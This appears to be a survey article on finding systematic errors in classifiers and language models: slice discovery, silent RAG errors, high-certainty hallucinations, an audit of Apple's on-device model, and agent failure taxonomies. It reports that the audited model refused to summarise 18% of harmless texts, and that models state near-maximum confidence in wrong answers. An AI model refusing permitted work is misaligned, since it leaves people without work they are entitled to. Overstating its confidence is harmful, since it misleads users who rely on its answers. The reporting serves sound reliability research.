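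Domino, the method the paper introduces, works in three steps. First, a network trained on both images and text converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have similar embeddings. A clustering algorithm then groups the images by their embeddings, true labels and the classifier's predictions. Finally, because the network can also embed text, Domino searches for a phrase that describes each cluster.

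Other methods group errors by a different kind of similarity. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups errors that depend on similar training examples, which may help an engineer find the data to correct. *CB-SLICE* (2026) is for models that first predict concepts a person can name, such as a bird's wing colour, and then derive the label from them. It groups errors by the concepts the model got wrong, so each group indicates the step at which its errors arose.

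### Testing slice discovery with planted errors

Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's weaknesses, so testing whether a method finds them is difficult. Eyuboglu and colleagues solved this by planting weaknesses in 1,235 test cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They used three kinds:

| Planted weakness | How they created it |
|---|---|
| Rare slice | A subgroup makes up only 1 to 10% of its class |
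| Misleading correlation | The label is correlated with something irrelevant, with a strength of 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Wrong labels | Up to 30% of a subgroup's labels are wrong |

A trained model may have weaknesses besides the planted one, and a discovery method that reported one of those would lose points despite being correct. To avoid this, Eyuboglu and colleagues also used simulated models whose errors outside the planted slice were random. They scored each method by how many of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice belonged to the planted slice.

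Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the slice's exact name in 35% of the test cases. It missed nearly two thirds of the slices, even though each matched a category that someone had already labelled. If such a tool finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the classifier has no systematic failures.

### When a cluster misleads

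A cluster can also suggest a failure class that doesn't exist. Suppose a detector misses 5% of stop signs in any weather, including 50 of 1,000 photographed in snow. A clustering algorithm might put 20 of those 50 into one group. Since every photo in the group shows snow and every one is an error, a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the detector is worse in snow. A company that acted on this conclusion might unnecessarily pay for more snow photos or delay its launch in cold regions.

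Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people draw correct conclusions from such clusters. They showed 15 participants 40 slices from two discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, and asked them to describe where they thought an object detector performed badly. For comparison, they also showed participants random samples of the detector's errors. They then found up to 40 images that matched each description and compared the detector's accuracy on them with its accuracy on a sample of the same kind of object.

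Participants formed correct hypotheses more often with the two discovery methods than with random errors. But the number of images in a slice that matched a participant's description had no significant association with whether the hypothesis was correct. Participants also often described the same slice differently. Earlier studies had counted a cluster as a success if people could easily describe it, and these results suggest that this was the wrong measure.

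Generating descriptions automatically doesn't remove the problem. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that machine-learning models often produced nonsensical descriptions of slices. Newer language models can probably write more sensible ones, but even an accurate description of the misleading snow cluster could be wrong about the detector.

The remedy is to collect inputs that fit the description, whether or not the classifier got them right, and measure the classifier's error rate on them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that tries to find all the examples that match a given description. It describes slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses and SemSlicer as a way to test them. The test should use fresh data where possible, because a search through hundreds of clusters will turn up some with high error rates by chance.

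Recent discovery methods build part of this check into the search. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires a slice's average loss to exceed the overall average by a set margin. *VISLIX* (2025) clusters an object detector's misses and false alarms, then adds nearby correct detections to each cluster before calculating the cluster's error rates. For a car detector, it found one cluster in airport settings and another with motorcycles. Adding correct detections would help in the snow example if the signs the detector recognised lie close to the ones it missed.

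Once a failure class has passed such a check, its description can serve as a detector. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest withholding the classifier's output whenever an input falls into a group with known errors. A white dog labelled "cat" with a confidence of 0.99 would then go to a reviewer despite its score. Unless the description distinguishes white dogs from white cats, every white cat would also go to a reviewer, and the operator would have to pay for those reviews.

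## Language model answers that are wrong every time they are sampled

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can word the same answer in many ways, and commercial services often don't supply reliable probabilities for the text they return. Engineers therefore often estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times. If the answers differ in meaning, its confidence was probably low, and the question can go to a reviewer.

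Comparing repeated answers does not reveal a mistake the model makes every time. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, tested two question-answering systems with five samples per question. All five samples agreed on 42% of one system's errors and 59% of the other's.

### Semantic entropy

A word-for-word comparison would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. In 2023, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a measure that avoids this, called semantic entropy. A smaller language model checks for each pair of answers whether one implies or contradicts the other, and answers with the same meaning go into one group. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

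*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Five samples can give these results, among others:

| Size of groups | Calculation | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 ln 1 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 2 | −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2 | 1.61 |

The entropy formula doesn't take the correct answer into account, so five copies of the same wrong answer have an entropy of 0, just as five correct answers do.

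Five matching answers can be a coincidence. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, the probability that five samples all give that answer is 0.7⁵, or 17%. With twenty samples, the probability falls to 0.7²⁰, which is less than 0.1%. Taking more samples therefore exposes coincidental agreement, but it won't reveal an error that the model repeats nearly every time.

### A search that keeps finding the wrong pharaoh

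Julka studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and a language model answers from the passages it finds. One question was which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The right answer is Seti I, but the search turned up Ramesses II, who has a neighbouring temple. The model answered "Ramesses II" all five times it was sampled.

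The two systems searched differently. The first used dense retrieval, which converts the question and the passages into embeddings and picks the passages most similar to the question. The second used a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other entities and the relations between them. The second system found entities from the question in the graph and followed their links, or used dense retrieval if it had no good starting point. Both systems used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the answers.

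Julka ran both on 1,180 questions from six sets. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. A second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with 92 to 99% of its verdicts on free-text answers. Julka counted an error as silent if all five answers had the same meaning and a second measure, based on the answers' embeddings, also showed no variation.

| Question set | Silent errors, dense retrieval | Silent errors, knowledge graph |
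|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical, yes/no/maybe) | 84% of 25 | 67% of 27 |
| RealMedQA (clinical) | 9% of 11 | 8% of 12 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 59% of 78 | 46% of 94 |
| HotpotQA FullWiki (larger shared collection) | 45% of 58 | 18% of 73 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (Wikipedia) | 79% of 61 | 55% of 76 |
| MuSiQue (long chains of facts) | 51% of 47 | 42% of 57 |
| All | 59% of 280 | 42% of 339 |

The high rates on PubMedQA are unsurprising, because its questions have only three possible answers, which limits how much a model's sampled answers can vary. On RealMedQA each system made only one silent error, so the true rate could easily be above 30%. The study used only one language model, an inexpensive one from 2024, and current models may have different rates.

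The definition of a silent error is strict. If answers only have to match in meaning, the share of errors that count as silent rises to 67% for dense retrieval and 52% for the graph. An operator who tolerates one different answer in five, and so sets the alarm just above 0.50 nats, would miss 84% of the errors for dense retrieval and 69% for the graph.

These rates limit every method that relies only on disagreement between samples. When all five samples agree, such a method cannot distinguish a silent error from a correct answer. It can therefore detect at most 41% of the errors under dense retrieval and 58% with the graph, unless it flags every unanimous answer, including the correct ones.

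Taking more samples would reveal more of these errors if the answers agreed mostly by chance. Julka tested this with 20 samples per question on 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, using dense retrieval. All 20 answers agreed on 68% of the errors, compared with 79% in the larger run with five samples. A wrong answer with a probability below 0.86 would produce 20 matching samples less than 5% of the time, so the model must give most of these wrong answers almost every time.

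### Why the samples agree

Every sampled answer depends on the documents that the search returned:

*p*(answer | question) = Σ *p*(answer | question, documents) · *p*(documents | question),

where the sum runs over all the sets of documents that the search might return. If the search returns the same set nearly every time, one term dominates. New samples then vary only through the randomness in the model's choice of words. The samples share a cause of failure, much as the sensors on flight 1829 shared the same cold air.

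Julka calls this retrieval-state lock-in. The search either keeps returning a coherent set of documents about the wrong thing, as with Ramesses II, or keeps returning nothing, so the model answers from what it learned in training.

To provoke the problem, Julka switched off the graph system's fallbacks and several other aids. On RealMedQA, accuracy fell from 95% to 67%, and 48 of the 66 errors were silent. Wrong answers now varied less than correct ones, and the embedding measure had an AUROC of 0.23, far worse than guessing. An operator who relied on it would have sent correct answers to review ahead of wrong ones. The search had returned nothing for any of the 48 silent errors, so a much simpler check for empty search results would have flagged them all.

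With the fallbacks on, the graph system made 141 silent errors. The logs record the search route for 89 of them, and in every case the search had found something. Bad documents may not have caused those errors, since the model may have ignored good documents or the reference answer may have been debatable. Julka therefore treats the share of silent errors as an upper limit on how often lock-in occurs. In a separate run on HotpotQA FullWiki, wrong answers varied less when the five searches had returned more similar results, which gives some support for the mechanism, although the correlations were weak (−0.23 to −0.30).

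### Errors on questions a model can answer

Models also make stable errors when they are given no documents. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty to questions it can answer correctly. A larger follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), refined the method. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B, versions of all three trained to follow instructions, and the larger Gemma-2-27B.

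In the follow-up, the researchers first established which questions each model could answer. They put each question to the model six times, after three worked examples, and compared the answers with the reference. If all six were correct, they counted the model as having the knowledge, which happened for about two thirds of the questions in the trivia collection TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions, a harder collection. If none was correct, they counted the knowledge as missing. Few questions fell in between.

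The follow-up study then repeated the questions each model could answer, but with a different introduction. The earlier study had used two introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. The other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test. The follow-up added other personas, instructions to be truthful, and requests resembling those of real users. Depending on the model, the question collection and the introduction, 4 to 14% of the answers were now wrong. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the introduction asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. The new prompts also had one worked example instead of three, which may explain part of the change.

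The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token (a word or part of a word), the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and a version of semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones, using equal numbers of both. In the earlier study, 10 to 40% of the errors had certainty above the threshold, compared with 9 to 43% in the follow-up.

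These are shares of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, not of all answers. When certainty is measured by first-token probability, they imply that Mistral was wrong with high certainty on roughly 0.9% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer and 3.6% of those from Natural Questions.

In one of the earlier tests with Mistral, an answer could also count as "certain" with a first-token probability of only 0.5. Unlike Maurer and Bennette's ratio, the 9 to 43% range is not adjusted for the number of errors that would be expected even if the scores were calibrated.

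These errors recur, which is better evidence that they are more than noise. Simhi and colleagues compared Mistral's high-certainty errors on Natural Questions under pairs of different introductions. On average, 41% of the questions with such an error under at least one introduction had one under both, compared with 14% for random selections of errors of the same size.

### Classes of error and their remedies

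Simhi and colleagues combine knowledge and certainty into four failure classes. The remedies in the last column follow from the likely cause of each.

| Class | Can the model answer correctly under another prompt? | Certainty | Plausible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | Yes | Low | Compare several samples |
| Certainty misalignment | Yes | High | Rephrase the question or examine the model's internal activations |
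| Informed hedging | No | Low | Supply documents or answer "I don't know" |
| Uninformed guess | No | High | Supply documents and check the answer against them |

A steering experiment supports the distinction between missing and unused knowledge. Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while the model produces an answer. The researchers averaged the activations for correct answers and for errors, then added a multiple of the difference to the activations for new questions. This adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already contains the right answer. On TriviaQA, across all three models, steering corrected 13 to 21% of errors on questions whose answers the model knew and 5 to 7% of other errors, so most errors of both kinds remained.

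Rephrasing the prompt is easier and doesn't require access to the model's internals. The follow-up's figures for the overlap between introductions imply that an error made under one recurs under another about 45 to 64% of the time, if both produce a similar number of errors. Asking again in a different style would therefore expose roughly half of the errors the model makes despite knowing the answer. It would probably expose a smaller share of the errors it makes with high certainty, since those recur more often.

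The classes in Julka's study depend on what the search returned. If it returned nothing, the system needs to search again or refuse to answer, and if it returned the wrong documents, the system needs different ones. Taking more samples doesn't fix either problem.

An operator can't sort a live answer into Simhi and colleagues' classes, because testing whether the model has the relevant knowledge requires the reference answer. The classes are useful before deployment. If a test shows that most of a model's errors come from missing knowledge, adding a search system makes sense, but adding documents may help less if most errors occur despite the model having the knowledge.

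### How far does guessing explain certain errors?

A widely discussed explanation for false answers is that training rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) develops this explanation in two steps, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of observations that occur once to estimate the probability that the next observation is something new. The proof also assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated. For calibrated probabilities and 100 million training examples, the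 corrections in the formula lower the minimum error rate from 20% to about 18%.

In the second stage of training, developers could train the model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't have the answer. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than saying so. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this scoring.

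*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above 0.9. The penalty has the same effect as Chow's threshold for rejection.

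Guesses of this kind often vary from sample to sample. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. Three different answers have an entropy of 1.10 nats, so comparing samples would easily have caught the error.

The usual scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, favors a model that repeats its best guess. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% of being right. A model that samples the answers in these proportions scores 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345 points on average. A model that always gives the first answer averages 0.40. Its samples always agree, but that answer has a 60% chance of being wrong. Training for such tests could therefore turn uncertain guesses into errors that comparing samples would not detect.

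Some measurements fit this account. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, about 20% of the Mistral base model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of errors from the version trained to follow instructions had a certainty of at least 0.9.

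But base models also made errors with certainty, and scoring in the second stage can't explain those because base models have been through only the first stage. Missing facts can't explain them either, since the models had answered the same questions correctly six times out of six. Confidence targets would not prevent them, because a model with 95% confidence in a wrong answer would still answer at a target of 90%. A RAG system that finds documents about the wrong pharaoh may also produce a wrong answer without guessing.

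Kalai and colleagues list other causes that explain stable errors better than guessing does. A model may repeat a falsehood from its training text, receive a prompt unlike anything in that text, or be poorly suited to a task. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells words out step by step, reliably counts letters. Guessing most convincingly explains uncertain errors about facts the model doesn't know, which sampling already detects best.

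### Checking the evidence

A RAG system can compare its answer with the documents it found. In Julka's study, a small language model judged whether each passage supported the answer, contradicted it or did neither. The score is

(1 − (supporting − contradicting) / all passages) / 2,

so it is 0 if every passage supports the answer, 0.5 if the passages are neutral or balanced, and 1 if every passage contradicts it. The answer "Ramesses II" had a score of 1, so this check caught an error on which the samples agreed.

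A second check tested whether links in the knowledge graph connected the answer to the question. Together, the two checks flagged 134 of the graph system's 141 silent errors, or 95%. The evidence check flagged 67 of these and the graph check flagged 127, often because it could not find the answer in the graph.

The two checks flagged 95% of silent errors, but they also flagged roughly 85% of all low-variation answers, so a flag barely distinguishes silent errors from the rest. The 85% is implied by the results of another rule Julka tried, which accepts an answer only if its samples vary less than is typical for its question set and neither check flags it. About half of the 1,117 answers, or 560, had low variation, and the rule accepted 86 of them.

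Still, 92% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 70% of all answers. Much of this difference comes from RealMedQA, which supplied 48 of the 86 accepted answers. All 48 were correct, but so were 95% of all the system's answers on that set. On the other five sets, 31 of the 38 accepted answers (82%) were correct, compared with 63% of all answers on those sets. People or another method would have to handle the 92% of answers that the system did not accept.

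The evidence check is especially unreliable when the documents are about the wrong thing, because they may support the wrong answer. For a question about the Baltic Cup, a football tournament, the answer was wrong even though the samples agreed, the passages appeared to support it and the graph linked it to the question. On RealMedQA, the judge found that 74% of the answers were neither supported nor contradicted, and the score ranked errors no better than chance. Asking the model to state its confidence also did no better than chance on 2WikiMultiHopQA, although it worked well in the clinical test with the fallbacks off.

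Julka suggests hiding the entity the search has settled on, searching again and checking whether the answer changes. This targets the cause more directly than new samples do, but it is still only a proposal. To measure how often the method catches errors, a tester could replace the correct documents with coherent ones about a similar person or place. Running the same questions with the correct documents would give the rate of false alarms.

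### Reading internal activations

A network's activations may contain evidence of an error that its text does not. Simhi and colleagues took activations from the fifteenth layer of each network and used them to train probes, which are simple classifiers that tell correct answers from errors. Probes trained on errors under one introduction did almost as well on errors under another, with a loss of less than 5%, so the activations for these errors apparently have something in common.

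Simhi and colleagues measured how well different methods prevent high-certainty errors, which a model makes with certainty despite knowing the correct answer. Special prompts, such as asking the model to reflect on its answer, prevented the smallest share of these errors on average. Methods based on the model's certainty did better, but much less well than they did on errors in general. Probes did best, and nearly as well on high-certainty errors as on errors in general. Raising the share of high-certainty errors in the probe's training data to 65% gave an improvement of 1 to 5% over existing methods. The researchers describe the gains as slight and the problem as open.

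Probes require access to a model's activations, which customers of a commercial service usually don't have. They also require labelled errors from the same model, because probes trained on a general collection of errors were worse at detecting a particular model's errors.

### Asking a second model

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Simhi and colleagues compared Llama, Mistral and Gemma in pairs, using only questions that both models in a pair could answer. The errors overlapped by 9 to 16%, which must be a share of the questions that at least one of the two models got wrong. The paper describes it as a share of all the questions both models could answer, but on TriviaQA no model got more than 6.4% of those questions wrong.

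Suppose both models can answer 1,000 questions and each gets 50 of them wrong under some prompt. With an overlap of 12%, they share about 11 errors, compared with two or three if their errors were independent. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs, the second model is useful, but less so than independence would suggest.

Comparing the two models' answers would expose at least 39 of the first model's 50 errors. It would also flag 39 correct answers on which only the second model was wrong, so about half of the alarms would be false, and another method would be needed to determine which model was right. The comparison would miss any of the 11 shared errors on which both models gave the same wrong answer. These estimates cover all errors made despite knowledge. The overlap may be larger for errors made with certainty, which Simhi and colleagues did not separate in this comparison.

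When one model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, a second model is less likely to answer it correctly. The sets of questions that Llama and Gemma could answer overlapped by about 82% on TriviaQA and 64% on Natural Questions. This implies that Gemma could answer only about a quarter of the TriviaQA questions that Llama could not, and about a sixth of those from Natural Questions.

Comparing two models' answers can reveal that neither is reliable. When Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the title of Kalai's dissertation, the models gave three different titles, all wrong. Two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they learned the same popular falsehood, or if a RAG system gives both of them the same wrong documents. The second model needs its own search to guard against shared documents.

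## An audit of a language model on users' devices

Sampling several answers or consulting a second model multiplies the work per question. An app on a phone often generates one answer and shows it unchecked. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited a model that Apple supplies for such apps. They asked whether a user, or a developer with few resources, could tell its confident errors from its correct answers.

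### The model and the test questions

Apple opened the model to outside developers with iOS 26 in September 2025 (Apple, 2025). According to Apple's introduction for developers, *Meet the Foundation Models framework* (2025), the model runs on the device and has 3 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Apple recommends it for jobs such as summarising and classifying text and warns that it is "not designed for world knowledge or advanced reasoning".

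Pandey and colleagues tested the general model that developers can build into their apps. Apple's published results are for a version that has extra training for particular tasks and is not available to developers. For comparison, the researchers gave the same questions to three open models of similar size, running on servers.

| Test set | Size | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (TriviaQA and Global-MMLU) | 2,900 | The answer doesn't match the reference answer |
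| Questions with a false premise, such as one about something that doesn't exist | 110 | The model answers instead of declining or correcting the premise |
| Answerable control questions | 150 | The model declines |
| Emails, news and technical texts to summarise | 310 | The model declines, or the summary isn't grounded in the text |

Fixed rules graded everything except the content of the summaries, which another language model judged. An answer counted as confident if the audited model rated its confidence in it at 80 or more out of 100.

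The researchers compared detectors on open-ended questions from TriviaQA and from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They split the questions into two fixed sets with no overlap, one for tuning and one for testing. A threshold tuned and tested on the same answers would look better than it is, because it would partly fit chance patterns in that sample.

### Confident errors and needless refusals

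The model's stated confidence on the factual questions averaged 98.8. This was 70 points higher than its accuracy, which implies that it answered about 29% of the questions correctly. Confident errors made up 68% of all its answers, compared with 66% for Gemma, 54% for Ministral and 36% for Llama.

The model confidently answered 69% of the questions with a false premise, compared with 7 to 26% for the other three models. It also refused to summarise 18% of the harmless texts, while the others refused none, and Apple's more permissive setting made no difference. A general instruction to be more cautious would therefore probably reduce confident answers to false premises but increase refusals of harmless texts.

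The low accuracy is unsurprising, given Apple's warning about world knowledge. The model did best of the four on summaries, which Apple does recommend, with 86% grounded in the text. A user who knew the error rate could distrust every factual answer, but to use any of them, the user would need a way to identify the correct 29%.

### What a reader could see

No people took part in the audit. Its claim that users cannot detect the errors is based on 15 measured features of the text, including its length, readability, hedging words, specific details and stated confidence. Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 confident short answers, of which 858 were correct, and trained classifiers to tell the correct answers from the errors using only these features. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, reached an AUROC of 0.548, and a more flexible classifier reached 0.566.

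The grading may have lowered these values slightly. Exact-match grading can mark a correct answer as wrong because of its wording, and such mistakes pull the AUROC towards 0.5. But even if a fifth of the answers marked wrong were correct, fixing the grades would only raise the AUROC from 0.548 to about 0.56.

The paper also states that this model's errors were harder to detect than those of any of the other three. This is inconsistent with the AUROC of 0.542 reported for Gemma. The AUROC was 0.591 for Llama and 0.641 for Ministral.

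A more serious limitation is that the features omit the answer's meaning. Someone who knows the subject may recognise a false answer however it is worded. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that measuring harm to users would require a study with people.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran such a study on three other models. In its first part, 122 people read a model's answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. Although the participants could read and think about the content, they did little better than the classifiers in the audit. Most lacked expert knowledge of the subjects, so the result may not apply to specialists.

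### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that the features are useless and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they don't, the features may still be useful, because a small sample often can't show that the assumption is false. For example, with 20 correct and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.62 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.77. The difference from 0.5 would not be significant, even though the true value could be well above 0.7.

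An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter in practice, then checks whether the data rule out an effect that large. Pandey and colleagues set the margin at an AUROC of 0.60, which they considered the minimum for a filter to be even marginally useful. They used the standard method of two one-sided tests, which amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins. The upper ends of the intervals for the two classifiers were about 0.57 and 0.58, so both passed.

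The features can carry some information even when a classifier passes the test. The 95% interval for the simple classifier runs from 0.525 to 0.571, which excludes 0.5, so an ordinary test would have found it significantly better than chance. The paper's phrase "statistically indistinguishable from chance" is therefore wrong. The data support the narrower conclusion that the visible features differ slightly between correct and wrong answers, but too little to be useful under the chosen margin. With a margin of 0.55, both classifiers would have failed the test.

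If the classifier's scores follow bell curves, a reviewer who checked the most suspicious tenth of these answers would find errors in about 78% of them, compared with about 72% in a random tenth.

### Cheap signals and repeated samples

A developer can also measure things that a user wouldn't normally see. Pandey and colleagues compared these signals on the open-ended questions:

| Signal | Answers generated | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, maths |
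|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging relative to checking in the reasoning text | 1 | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Both of these combined | 1 | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length of the response | 1 | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among samples | 5 | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Stated confidence failed to separate errors from correct answers because it was nearly always about 99, and the AUROC counts each tie as half. A few lower scores would hardly help, even if all of them fell on errors. If one error in ten got 60 and every other answer got 99, the AUROC would rise only from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, because nine tenths of the errors would still be tied with the correct answers.

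The small differences between this model's scores had almost nothing to do with whether its answers were correct, so recalibrating the scores wouldn't show a developer which answers to check. A narrow range of scores would be harmless if correct answers still scored higher than incorrect ones, as in the simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues.

Length helped detect failures only on the maths problems, probably because the model writes more when a problem is hard. Hedging added nothing once the researchers accounted for length. They let the model answer freely for this comparison because guided generation removes most of the reasoning text. Guided generation is a central feature of Apple's framework that forces the output into the developer's chosen format, so many apps would have little reasoning text to analyse.

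Agreement among five sampled answers was significantly better than the best low-compute signal on both tasks, though on maths it beat response length by only 0.11. Generating five answers uses battery and time, although a device can generate some of them in parallel.

Pandey and colleagues then built a filter that withholds an answer when the samples disagree too much. The percentages they report for 103 factual questions correspond to these counts:

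| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 44 | 59 |
| Shown to the user | 24 | 5 |
| Withheld | 20 | 54 |

The filter stopped 54 of 59 errors but also withheld nearly half of the correct answers. Of the 29 answers it showed, 17% were wrong, though with so few answers the true rate could be from about 6% to 36%. The filter would still miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

On 76 questions with a false premise, the filter reduced confident answers from 75% to 3%. Part of this reduction may come from the filter's general tendency to withhold answers, since it also withheld 72% of the answers to ordinary factual questions.

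### Stated confidence in other models

An audit of one model can disprove a general claim, such as that developers can rely on any model's stated confidence to catch its errors, but it can't show how common the problem is. Pandey and colleagues also didn't record the operating system version, and Apple may have changed the model since, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

Other small models have the same weakness. In the audit, the AUROC of stated confidence on the factual questions was between 0.47 and 0.52 for all four models, which is close to chance. Probes that read the models' internal activations reached 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions, so the models contain some information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't convey. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence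 more than 90% of the time.

Some large models do much better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. A model as confident and as accurate as Apple's was on the factual questions would score about 0.70.

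Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Opus used the whole range of probabilities and gave its correct answers clearly higher ones. But five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, did worst at 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%.

Even a very capable model can be badly overconfident on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 unsolved conjectures in geometry. The model estimated its chance of success at 62% on average but resolved only nine (10%). Its estimates still tended to be higher for the conjectures it resolved (AUROC 0.71), although with only nine successes the true AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.5, which is chance, to 0.9. If the ranking holds up, a mathematician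 could use it to choose which of the model's attempts to check first, while ignoring the percentages.

### Confident wording and people's reliance

Most users never ask for a percentage, so they have to judge an answer by its wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think". Hedging separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, about the same as for the visible features in the audit.

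Hedges can reduce people's reliance on wrong answers, but only if the hedges are in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and a model tries to pick it out and place it. The participants couldn't see the board, so they had to judge from the model's message whether it had chosen the right piece. When the messages were unaltered, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from correct ones at all.

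Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed uncertainty when the researchers knew that the placement was wrong. This group accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. For a third group, the researchers based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty, which had an AUROC of about 0.55. These participants deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. A developer who based hedges on the stated confidence of Apple's model would probably get a similar result, because that signal is no better.

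The successful messages differed from the originals in two ways, so the wording alone may not explain all of the improvement. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of tone. They gave 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral question, often with an error added, and varied only words such as "might" or "definitely". A confident tone lowered the odds that a participant reported an error by about 40% compared with a neutral one, while trust in the model stayed the same. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found that tone made little difference to how 115 people judged medical advice from a chatbot, but this is weaker evidence because the study didn't vary tone independently of accuracy.

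People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they didn't.

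## Sorting the failures of language model agents into classes

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles exchange messages. When the final result is wrong, the mistake that caused it may have happened dozens of steps earlier, and all the steps after it may look reasonable.

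*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a failure involving three agents. The first retrieves outdated information and makes a plausible but wrong plan from it, the second carries out the plan faithfully, and the third notices the problem late. An engineer could classify this as a failure of retrieval, planning or checking, and each classification suggests a different repair.

### How MAST got its 14 classes

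Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a taxonomy of failures called MAST from execution traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote and did. They analysed 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, without a fixed list of classes. They recorded what went wrong, compared notes and continued until further traces showed no new kinds of failure.

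Three annotators then independently labelled the same five traces, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. They did this again with new traces. To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

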